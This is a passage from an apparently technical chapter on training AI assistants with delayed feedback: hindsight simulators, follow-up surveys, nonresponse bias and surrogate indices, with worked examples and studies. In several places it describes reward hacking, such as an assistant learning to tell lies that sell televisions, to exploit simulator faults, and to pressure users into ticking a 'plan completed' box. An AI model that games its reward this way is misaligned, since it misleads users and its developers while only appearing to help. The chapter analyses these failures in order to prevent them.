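Ratings are harder to imitate. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to rate each of the assistant's answers before replying. They compared these ratings with people's ratings of 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing. For a 12-billion-parameter model, training raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.40, where 1 would mean that the simulator ranked the conversations exactly as people did. A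 trained 27-billion-parameter model reached only 0.38.

Using the simulated ratings as a training reward raised the share of task requirements that a small assistant met from 28.8% to 41.4%. A language model judged whether the requirements were met, so this doesn't establish that real users were more satisfied. Naous and colleagues also tested reactions to answers, not to their consequences. A developer using hindsight simulation has to ask some people how they feel after the outcome.

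### What happens as a result

RLHS's direct test of a weaker simulator replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B. On the shop's utility scale, the assistants trained with PPO scored as follows:

| Training feedback | True utility |
|---|---|
| Immediate | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, 70B simulator | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, assistant's own model | 0.12 |

The small simulator kept about 93% of the improvement. The difference between the two simulators may be due to chance, since the reported margins are 0.025 and 0.041. This is good evidence that hindsight simulation can work without a very strong simulator. However, Liang and colleagues write that the smaller model was less accurate but give no error rate, so it is unclear how much inaccuracy the method tolerated.

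The shop is also unusually easy to simulate, because a customer has few choices and the developer has already written down what decides the result. But if a user asks whether to confront a colleague who takes credit for their work, the result depends on how the colleague and their manager respond, and some of it may take months to appear. The developer has no specification sheet to check the simulator against, and the user may change their mind about what a good result would be.

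Using the assistant's own model as the simulator carries an extra risk in such cases. If the model wrongly predicts that a direct confrontation usually works, the assistant will recommend one and the simulator will show it working. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't help, because the mistake comes from the model they share. In the shop, the relevant facts come from the product list, so this problem hardly arises.

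Models struggle to predict results even in simple text worlds. In the household game from the previous section, play improved greatly once code made the predictions. Real events are harder to predict. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on weeks of recorded news, market data and social media posts. In one task, the agents had to raise an alert before a prediction market's price moved. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged at most 16 out of 100 on a score that penalizes both missed and false alerts. In a forecasting task, agents that ran on their own schedule kept revising their forecasts toward certainty, and many of those forecasts were wrong.

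Market moves are much harder to predict than whether a restaurant will be full, and the researchers left out stronger models because of their cost. The results therefore don't show how well the best current models forecast everyday consequences. The overconfidence still matters, because an evaluator who reads one confidently simulated outcome can't tell how uncertain it was.

### Noise, bias and errors that training exploits

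An overall accuracy figure can't show whether a simulator is safe to train on. In the earlier shop example, one simulator is right about a television 80% of the time, and the other assumes that 70% of televisions are suitable. Forecasts are often measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), where lower is better. If 70% of televisions really are suitable, the two simulators score 0.20 and 0.21, but, as the previous section showed, only the second rewards lies that sell televisions.

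What matters is which conversations the errors favor. Let $e$ be the simulated benefit minus the real benefit. Training ranks two kinds of advice wrongly if

$$\bar{e}_{\text{worse}} - \bar{e}_{\text{better}} > \bar{U}_{\text{better}} - \bar{U}_{\text{worse}},$$

where the bars denote averages and $U$ is the real benefit. In the shop, an honest refusal is really worth 1 point more than a lie that sells an unsuitable television. The 80% simulator overrates the lie by only 0.4 points, but the 70% assumption overrates it by 1.4, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

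Harmless noise in the simulator's predictions varies from case to case but averages about the same for every kind of advice. In validation data, the average error for cautious advice will then be close to the average error for bold advice, even if individual predictions are far off.

Bias shows up as a difference in the simulator's average error between kinds of advice. For example, simulated users might follow through on ambitious plans far more often than real users, which would give the assistant too much credit for proposing them. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer needs 400 cases of each kind of advice to estimate the difference to within about 0.14 points, and about 3,100 of each to estimate it to within 0.05.

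Held-out cases may not reveal errors that the assistant can learn to exploit, because the current assistant rarely writes the answers that trigger them. For instance, a simulator might assume that any plan with a weekly timetable gets completed. If one answer in 1,000 contains a timetable, validation will probably miss the fault, but the assistant will learn during training to give everyone a timetable.

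The developer can search for such faults by generating many answers to each question and keeping those with the highest simulated benefit. Some of these will score too high through luck. Among 100 equally good answers with random, normally distributed errors in their scores, the top score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Scoring the selected answers again with new simulated futures removes the luck from random sampling but not a fault in the simulator, so the developer also needs real outcomes for those answers. If their simulated benefit is high but their real benefit is ordinary, the assistant will learn to exploit the difference.

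### Replaying what happened

Sometimes a developer can use recorded events instead of a simulator. In *ReLiveGym*, a simulated clock limits an agent to the news and prices available by the day on which it acts. All the data come from after March 1, 2026, later than the tested models' known training cutoffs, so the models can't remember what happened. Jin and colleagues use the replay to evaluate agents, but developers could use the same approach to supply outcomes for training.

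Replay works well when the user's action doesn't change the relevant events. If an assistant advises someone on when to leave for the airport, the developer can look up that day's traffic and flight delays and work out whether each departure time would have been early enough, including times the traveler didn't choose. This works because one more car makes almost no difference to the traffic.

Replaying a record can't show how a different action would have turned out when the outcome depends on how the world responds to the user. For example, the record of a user's angry message to their landlord includes the landlord's reply, but not the reply a polite message would have received. Comparing it with the records of users who wrote politely isn't enough, because those users may have had friendlier landlords. Replay can also fail when many people follow the same advice, since an assistant that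 sends thousands of drivers down one road will change the traffic.

Random assignment partly solves this. If an earlier experiment randomly suggested a polite or a firm message, its records show the average result of each suggestion. They can't show what a particular user would have gained from the other suggestion, or what effect a message that nobody sent would have had.

### A validation procedure

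1. List the main kinds of advice the assistant might give and the actions users might take. Before seeing any results, decide the smallest difference in benefit that training has to rank correctly.
2. Collect real cases with recorded outcomes, all later than the simulator's training data, and reserve some for the final test. Where several answers are acceptable, assign them at random.
3. Test the predicted action, result and feeling separately, starting each time from the real inputs.
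4. Compare the simulator with a simple baseline, such as always predicting the average outcome, and compare its average errors across kinds of advice and groups of users.
5. Search for answers that the simulator overrates. Have people check them for danger, then collect real outcomes for the safe ones.
6. Train a trial version of the assistant and repeat the comparison on its answers. Stop if simulated benefit keeps rising while real benefit does not.

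A developer should not train on a simulator if there are no real outcomes to compare it with, however plausible its stories sound. The same applies if it can't beat the baseline or its errors could plausibly favor worse advice enough to outweigh the real difference in benefit. To rule out such errors, the developer should use the upper end of the confidence interval for their size, not the average, because a small validation set can make a biased simulator look safe.

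Passing on average is also not enough if the simulator fails for a group the assistant will serve, such as people who describe their symptoms badly. When the worst outcome is rare but severe, a few hundred accurate predictions about ordinary cases don't justify trusting the simulator with dangerous ones. A developer might still use it for low-risk questions and leave medical emergencies out of the training data.

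## Asking real users again after the outcome

Developers need real outcomes to check a simulator, and if they collect enough, they can also train on them directly. They can collect outcomes by asking users for a follow-up rating. This avoids the simulator's errors, but people forget, and many never reply.

### Whom to ask and when

The developer should pick conversations at random soon after they end, before anyone knows how they turned out. A feedback button in the app isn't enough, because only people who feel like using it will answer. The chance of being picked can differ between users. For example, the developer might ask 20% of the users who said they would act on the advice and 5% of the rest. Each answer from the first group should then count a quarter as much as an answer from the second.

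How long to wait depends on the advice. A user can judge a restaurant recommendation the next morning, a television after a few weeks and a change of career perhaps after a year. If the developer asks too soon, the result can even be the opposite of what it would be later. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with staff from seven online platforms and give two examples. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were about 0.4% more active by measures such as posts viewed, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

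To find a suitable delay, the developer can randomly assign users to be asked after one week, one month or three months. If the average answer still changes between one month and three months, one month is too early. The developer should ask each user only once, because a question after one week could prompt them to act and change the later outcome.

The message should remind users what they asked, what the assistant recommended and when. It should leave out the assistant's arguments, which might persuade them again, and their earlier rating, which they might repeat.

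### Following, working and wanting it again

The developer should ask users separately whether they followed the advice, whether it worked, and whether they would want the same advice again in the same situation. A single question such as "Was the advice helpful?" mixes these answers together.

| Followed it? | Did it work? | Want it again? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Reasonable advice, bad luck |
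| Yes | Yes | No | Good luck, or a success that cost too much |
| Yes | No | No | Poor advice, or a user who judges it only by the result |
| No | – | No | Advice that was unwelcome or impractical |

The traveler who left three hours early and still missed the flight belongs in the top row. Outcome bias can affect whether a user says they would want the same advice again, and the assistant may also have changed what the user wants. That answer is therefore better as a check on the other answers than as the reward. The developer should also ask people who ignored the advice how things turned out, because any comparison of versions should include them.

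Wording affects the answers too. Participants in the workshop said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding." When following up on advice, asking a factual question such as "Do you still have the television?" gives users less room to be polite.

### How video platforms use survey answers

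Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that each person sees, already use surveys on a large scale. YouTube explained in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos they give four or five stars as "valued watchtime." Most viewers don't answer, so the company trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given, and checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

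Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system. Facebook randomly selects viewing sessions and asks users how well a video matches their interests. Its older rules were right 48.3% of the time when they identified a video as a match, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the answers. The ranking system moves videos up or down according to the model's predictions.

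TikTok's method, which Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe, shows how such predictions enter a ranking. Each video's score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i + \text{other predictions},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the viewer would give survey answer $i$, such as "I don't like it," and $w_i$ is the weight the company gives that answer. The other predictions include how likely the viewer is to like or share the video.

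Survey answers are extremely rare on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of viewers click on it, which makes less than one answer per 10,000 views. The researchers gave the survey data its own part of the ranking model so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time wouldn't drown it out.

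All three companies report improvements from adding predicted survey answers:

| Platform | Change in survey answers | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou (two parts of the app) | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% |
| TikTok | "Inappropriate" −2.1% | Reports −1.8%, dislikes −2.6% |

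These results don't establish a lasting benefit. Kuaishou's test ran for only seven days, and its measure of whether people kept returning rose by 0.04%. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence linking predicted survey answers to long-term use, though they write that several platforms had found such a link. Participants also agreed that most changes to ranking are too small to measurably change people's overall satisfaction with a platform.

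Most of these surveys collect immediate feedback, although it is more informative than a click. Kuaishou's survey can appear after seven seconds of a video. Immediate feedback may be fine for entertainment, whose value lies mostly in the watching, but not for advice. Some platforms come closer to hindsight by asking people about their last session when they next open the app, but this misses everyone who never comes back. Satisfaction also doesn't guarantee accuracy. YouTube points out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, so it also has people assess the quality of information.

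A developer could train a similar model to predict users' follow-up ratings and use its predictions as a reward. The predictions may be weak. At one platform in the workshop, such predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions are also riskier for an assistant than for a video feed, because an assistant can learn to write whatever the predictor overrates, while a ranking system can only choose among existing videos.

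### The same question two weeks apart

A career-coaching trial is the clearest example of asking users of a conversational assistant the same question twice. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three goals with a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet, with a written questionnaire, or with no help. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend their method, from 0 to 10, right afterward and again about two weeks later. At the follow-up, the researchers reminded them of their goals and asked how much progress they had made.

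The table gives the chatbot's lead in standard deviations, for the 323 people who completed both surveys and passed the attention checks:

| Compared with | Willingness to recommend, immediately | Willingness to recommend, two weeks later | Progress on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Questionnaire | 0.52 | Not significant | 0.08 (not significant) |

The immediate ratings correctly ranked the chatbot above no help, but showed a much larger lead than the later ratings did. They also favored the chatbot over the questionnaire, although people made about as much progress with the questionnaire. A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have overestimated how much the conversation added to a list of written questions.

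The chatbot's lead must have shrunk partly because people who hadn't used it came to think better of their own method, since the average rating across all three groups rose from 5.68 to 5.94. A loss of enthusiasm for the chatbot would not by itself have raised the average. Perhaps some non-users were pleased to find they had made progress without it.

The close match between later ratings and progress may be partly a coincidence. Participants reported both in the same survey, so a good mood could have raised both. The comparison of ratings was also exploratory. The groups set different kinds of goals, too. About 40% of the chatbot group's goals had nothing to do with work, compared with 13% for people without help and 11% for the questionnaire group. In the questionnaire group, 53 people quit during the first session, which had a 20-minute minimum, so those who remained may have been unusually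 patient.

### When dissatisfied users don't answer

Suppose a developer sends a follow-up question to 1,000 users, of whom 600 are satisfied and 400 are not. If 40% of the satisfied users answer but only 10% of the dissatisfied ones do, the developer receives 240 good reports and 40 bad ones, so 86% of users appear to be satisfied when only 60% are. Asking 100,000 users would produce the same wrong figure with a narrower confidence interval. Without assumptions about the 720 people who did not answer, the developer can say only that the true figure is between 24% and 96%.

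Real response rates are often much lower. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues studied a large recommender system in which about 2% of people answered. They found that higher ratings went with higher response rates. In the survey described in *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), about 0.6% answered.

This bias does not always change which version of an assistant scores higher. If another version satisfied 70% of its users and people answered at the same rates as before, 90% of the answers would be positive. The developer would still pick the better version, though its real lead of 10 points would appear to be less than 5. The ranking becomes unreliable when the version itself affects who answers, for example if a charming assistant made disappointed users reluctant to complain.

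Random assignment doesn't prevent this. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated two versions of a product that satisfied users equally well. When 15% of one group and 9% of the other answered, and the chance of answering was related to satisfaction, one version appeared 7 points better. An assistant trained on such data could learn to give advice that harms users who then don't answer.

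A common remedy is to give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply. In the example, suppose the users are 500 younger people, 400 of them satisfied, and 500 older people, 200 of them satisfied. With the response rates above, the developer gets these answers:

| Group | Satisfied answers | Dissatisfied answers | Apparent satisfaction | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
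| Younger | 160 | 10 | 94% | 80% |
| Older | 80 | 30 | 73% | 40% |

Weighting the two groups equally lowers the estimate only from 86% to 83%. The method assumes that, among people with the same known traits, those who answer are as satisfied as those who don't. Here, satisfied people in both groups are four times as likely to answer as dissatisfied people, and weighting by age doesn't correct for that.

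Christakopoulou and colleagues used a more refined version of this remedy. They trained a model to predict each person's chance of answering, and gave more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to reply. The weighting was useful, because people in a live test had fewer dissatisfying experiences when the system used the resulting satisfaction predictions. But the researchers measured the accuracy of those predictions only on people who had answered, so they can't show how accurate the predictions are for people who did not.

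It works better to draw a random sample of the people who did not answer and try much harder to reach them, for example with a phone call or a payment. The 720 people in the example include 360 satisfied and 360 dissatisfied users. If the developer reaches all of a random sample of 100, about 50 will be satisfied, and the combined estimate is

$$0.28 \times 0.857 + 0.72 \times 0.50 = 0.60,$$

which is correct, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Even an incomplete effort helps. If 70% of the satisfied people in the sample respond and 50% of the dissatisfied ones do, the estimate is 66%, still far closer to the truth than 86%. For the same money, it is usually better to pursue 100 people persistently than to send one more reminder to all 720.

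### A year later on Character.AI

A long delay makes it harder to find people again. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and invited them back about a year later. Of these, 439 (37.1%) returned.

Most of the participants who did not return could not be reached. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Of the remaining 478 or so, roughly 92% took part again. A developer planning a long follow-up might therefore gain more from collecting a second way to reach people than from raising the payment.

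The people who returned had used the chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than the original group, so a simple average would not represent that group. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results for a possible link between returning and the outcome. The correction depends on assumptions about that link, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove all the bias from unmeasured differences.

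Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. A survey inside the app would have missed all of them, and people who leave may include those with the worst experiences. The study found that continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But it didn't assign people to use the chatbots more or less, so the link may exist because unhappy people used them more.

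### Memory and the effect of being asked

People who do answer may not remember correctly. When Schimpf and colleagues asked for comments after two weeks, 19% to 29% of each group's comments mentioned forgetting the goals or losing track of them. The developer can look up what the assistant said, but often only the user knows what they did in response. Purchase or return records can help if the user agrees to share them. Otherwise, the developer should ask about specific actions and offer "I don't remember" as an answer, which is better than a guess.

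Because of hindsight bias, a developer who wants to know how confident someone felt about the advice has to ask before the outcome.

A follow-up can also change the behavior it measures. Schimpf and colleagues cite a review of 138 experiments in which monitoring people's progress improved their success in reaching goals by 0.40 standard deviations on average. Someone who expects a question about their new exercise plan may exercise more, which would make the plan look better than it is for people who don't expect one. The developer can reduce this effect by getting users' permission to ask occasional questions, without telling them which advice the questions will cover.

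Requests for feedback can also annoy people. To measure this, a developer can ask a random group of users and not the rest, as researchers did in *When a voice assistant asks for feedback*.

### Privacy and cost

To connect an outcome with the advice behind it, the developer has to keep the conversation and a way to reach the user until the follow-up. For advice about health or a marriage, both that record and the follow-up message are sensitive. A notification asking whether a user has left their husband could appear on a phone that the husband can see. The first message should therefore mention only a question about an earlier conversation, and the user should see the details after logging in.

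Repeated follow-ups can build a detailed profile of a user. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that details people share for separate purposes can reveal more when combined. A developer can limit this by storing only the advice and the answers, deleting the link to the user's identity once the follow-up is complete, and never using the answers for advertising.

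Participants in the Character.AI study received $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second. Including payments to people who never returned, but not staff time or fees, the cost was about $21 for each person who completed both. Liang and colleagues generated 11,000 comparisons for each assistant in RLHS, and collecting that many pairs of answers from real users at the same price would cost about $230,000. A single question in an app would be far cheaper, but fewer people would answer it. It may make sense to simulate most of the training data and use real follow-ups to check it.

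### Who bears the bad outcomes

When the feedback comes from real users, every bad outcome in the training data happened to someone, who may have wasted money because the assistant misled them. Using simulated customers avoids this harm.

Following up on advice that an assistant already gives doesn't add to any harm it causes and may help reduce it. Deliberately giving some people different advice to compare the results raises a greater ethical problem. This is easiest to justify when the developer doesn't know which version is better, both seem safe, and users have agreed to take part. A developer with good reason to think that one version is worse should not give it to people just to obtain negative examples. The studies by Schimpf and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both had approval from an ethics board and informed consent from participants, a reasonable standard for a developer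 whose experiment could affect someone's health, savings or relationships.

When advice could be dangerous, experts should screen the answers before users see them, as a filter did in the UK advice trial. The developer has to accept that it won't learn from real outcomes how harmful the blocked answers would have been.

People outside the experiment can also be harmed while the developer waits for follow-up answers. If 10,000 people a day receive advice that harms one in 100 of them, 3,000 will have been harmed by the time the first 30-day answers arrive. The developer should investigate early complaints immediately and decide before the test how many serious reports will stop it. If a follow-up shows that someone is still in trouble because of the advice, the developer should offer help as well as record the low rating.

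## Predicting late outcomes from early measurements

A developer who waits 90 days for an outcome before each update can make only about four updates a year. A surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome, lets the developer judge new versions sooner. Medical researchers have long seen surrogates give misleading results.

### Surrogates in medicine

A trial of a cancer drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, but only months to show whether their tumors shrink. Patients whose tumors shrink may also live longer, so it is tempting to judge the drug by the tumors. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter standard than correlation. A measurement counts as a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. This requires the surrogate to capture everything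 the treatment does to the outcome. With $W$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome, a simplified form of the criterion is

$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S).$$

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a late outcome, so it has to predict that outcome. Once a doctor knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the forecast. Tumor shrinkage fails this second requirement if a drug shrinks tumors but poisons some patients, because patients who take the drug die more often than others whose tumors shrank equally.

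Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this standard is. Researchers hoped to judge screening programs by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that all other cancers carry almost no risk of death, yet narrow enough that screened and unscreened women diagnosed with advanced cancer face the same risk of dying. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic.

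The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death, and the drugs suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack to one of two drugs or a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of 10 months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines this *surrogate paradox* as a treatment improving a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but making the outcome worse.

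### How the surrogate index works

One early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a single prediction. For an assistant, the method works like this:

1. The developer takes past users whose late outcomes are known and collects several early measurements for each, such as whether they finished a plan and whether they had acted on it within a week.
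2. The developer fits a model that predicts the late outcome from these measurements and from facts about the user recorded beforehand. The model's prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. In a new experiment, the developer randomly assigns users to two versions and collects the same early measurements.
4. The developer calculates the index for every new user and compares the averages for the two versions.

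Let $X$ be the facts recorded beforehand, and let $P$ show whether a user belongs to the old data ($O$) or the new experiment ($E$). The index is

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\, X=x,\, P=O\,],$$

and the estimated effect of the new version ($W=1$) compared with the old one ($W=0$) is

$$\hat{\tau} = \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{W=1} - \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{W=0}.$$

The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, $\perp$ means "is independent of," and $Y(0)$, $Y(1)$, $S(0)$ and $S(1)$ are the results a user would have with each version.

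| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | $W \perp (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) \mid X, P=E$ | Apart from the recorded facts, the users of the two versions are alike |
| Surrogacy | $W \perp Y \mid S, X, P=E$ | New users with the same facts and early measurements do equally well later, whichever version they used |
| Comparability | $P \perp Y \mid S, X$ | Old and new users with the same facts and early measurements do equally well later |

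The old data must also cover the full range of early measurements in the new experiment. Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness but not the other two assumptions. The developer can't test those two with the two datasets alone, because the old data don't show what each version does and the new data don't yet include the late outcome.

### Nine years of job-training data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California program that helped welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, researchers had randomly assigned people to the program or a control group, and the data cover nine years of their outcomes. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside, with 5,445 participants, as the new experiment and set its late outcomes aside. The old data came from 13,725 people in three other places. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

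In Riverside, the program raised average employment over the 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The table compares the index with the simpler assumption that the average effect so far would last:

| Quarters of early data | Estimate if the effect so far lasts (points) | Estimate from the surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
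| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while the simpler estimate was almost double the true effect because the program's benefit faded. The index also predicted an earnings gain of $239 per quarter, close to the true gain of $249.

The test is encouraging, but it also shows how much the method depends on knowing which measurements to use. Applying the index after one quarter would have given an estimate about a sixth the size of the true effect, and researchers need the late outcomes to find out that six quarters are enough. Those six quarters are also part of the 36-quarter average, so a sixth of the outcome was already known at that point.

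Athey and colleagues checked the assumptions against data they had set aside. At six quarters, surrogacy passed but comparability failed, though the estimate was still about right. Without assuming surrogacy, they could say only that the effect on employment was between −18.6 and 12.4 points. They recommend building a library of indices that have matched late outcomes in several studies, so that researchers don't have to accept the assumptions without evidence each time.

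### A "plan completed" mark on day 3

Suppose an assistant helps people plan a job search, and users can mark their plan as completed. In past data, 70% of the users who had done so by day 3 had benefited by day 90, compared with 30% of the rest. A new version of the assistant raises completion from 40% to 50%. The predicted benefit is

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 46\%$$

for the old version and

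$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 50\%$$

for the new one, a gain of 4 points.

This prediction is available 87 days before the real outcome and looks more precise than a direct measurement would be. With 400 users per version, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points if the 70% and 30% are known exactly. A direct measurement of a 4-point gain would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, too wide to rule out no effect.

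But suppose the new version gets its extra completions by urging people to tick the box, and benefit among completers falls to 55%. The true figure for the new version is then

$$0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 42.5\%,$$

which is a loss of 3.5 points. The confidence interval gave no warning because it allows for chance but not for a failure of surrogacy.

Users ticking the box without finishing the plan would not by itself lower the overall rate of benefit. If the extra completers still benefited at the 30% rate of people who don't complete a plan, the rate among all completers would fall to 62% and the overall rate would stay at 46%. A fall to 55% among completers means the urging did harm, perhaps because some users ticked the box and then stopped working on the plan.

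The developer needs day-90 outcomes to find this out, but fewer than it needs to measure the overall loss. With 400 users per version, the 15-point fall among completers has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is clearly visible. The overall loss of 3.5 points has a margin of about 7, so it could easily be chance.

The prediction can be too high even when nobody is gaming the box. Motivated people are more likely both to finish a plan and to find a job. If finishing raises a person's chance of benefit by only 20 points, and motivation explains the rest of the 40-point difference, the new version raises the benefit rate by 2 points instead of the predicted 4. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026)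 extends the method to cases with unobserved confounding. A developer with enough past experiments can instead use them to estimate how much benefit rose when a new version raised completion.

### What streaming services have found

Netflix has published one of the largest checks of a surrogate index against later results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation algorithms with the existing ones. They predicted each version's 63-day result from the same metric over the first 14 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the real results about 95% of the time.

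The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the real results were not statistically significant, and a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed with all of those. The 95% also seems inconsistent with the paper's other numbers. If 79% of the real results and 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, at least 7.5% of the conclusions must have differed, not 5%.

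The launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days and none were significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant benefit at 63 days. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that shorter tests would still be worthwhile, because Netflix could run more of them. Their argument is reasonable when the main risk is missing an improvement, but less so for an assistant whose rare failures are severe.

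Like Netflix, other online platforms mostly find that early and late results agree. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign over time, and it was often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term metric than the same metric measured early. Reversals were more common with pricing, aggressive ways of making money from games, and changes to content quality. For instance, when Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Changes to an assistant's honesty or flattery seem closest to the content-quality cases, so the general agreement between early and late results may not hold for them.

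Spotify has gone further and used predictions of late outcomes to choose what people see. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes an earlier system that recommends podcasts according to the listening habits they are likely to create. For shows that are new to a listener, the score is

$$P(\text{tries the show} \mid \text{sees it}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{days of listening over 60 days} \mid \text{tries it}].$$

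The system needed 60 days of data before it could estimate the second factor for a newly released show. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that wait by using older shows to learn how listening on each day relates to listening on later days. For a new show, the model starts from the typical pattern and revises its 60-day estimate as each day's data arrive, so actual listening data gradually replace the prediction.

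In simulations with 200 shows, an algorithm that optimized for listeners coming back on the second day chose worse shows throughout. An algorithm that waited for full results did about as badly for the first 60 days. The algorithm that revised its estimates daily did almost as well as an imaginary one that learned all the outcomes immediately.

Spotify then compared daily revision with the older system in a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, daily revision increased listening days per recommendation seen by more than 50% over the next 60 days. Across all shows the increase was 7%, although people tried slightly fewer new shows per recommendation. Judging the two systems by how many shows people tried would therefore have favored the older one, even though it led to less listening.

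These late results were measured, not predicted, so they show that a system can improve a late outcome by optimizing an early forecast of it. But the outcome was time spent listening, which is weaker evidence of benefit than finding a job.

### Why training can break a surrogate that worked

Under Prentice's definition, a measurement is a surrogate only for the particular treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Each training update in effect creates a new treatment, because it produces a new version of the assistant. Even if the day-3 mark ranked two earlier versions correctly, it may not rank the next one correctly.

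Training on the index also favors new versions that score well on it. Nobody designed the two earlier versions to collect ticks, so completion probably rose because the planning help had improved. Once the developer uses the index as a reward, each tick adds 0.4, whether the user finished a useful plan or gave in to pressure from the assistant. If pressure produces ticks more easily, training will favor it. This is Goodhart's law again, and more data from the earlier versions won't prevent it, because those versions seldom pressured users.

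People can do the same thing without machine learning. Sigerson and colleagues report a workshop participant's example in which past experiments show that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. A team then sends users a notification every 7 days, which raises 7-day engagement but stops it from predicting 60-day engagement.

Using several early measurements makes a surrogate harder to game. Athey and colleagues give the example of judging advertisements by clicks. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so judging by clicks overrates clickbait, which gets clicks without creating interest. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces this error. An assistant trained hard enough may still learn to raise all of the measurements. It is safer to include some that it can't easily influence, such as an employer's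 confirmation of an interview instead of a box the user ticks.

Optimizing a surrogate index can work when the system has only a few actions to choose from. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared customer-targeting rules by 18-month revenue. Rules learned from a surrogate index did better than the company's existing practice, while rules learned from the first months' revenue did not detectably improve on it. Training a targeting rule or a video feed offers far fewer ways to exploit the surrogate than training an assistant does.

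### Rechecking the surrogate against late outcomes

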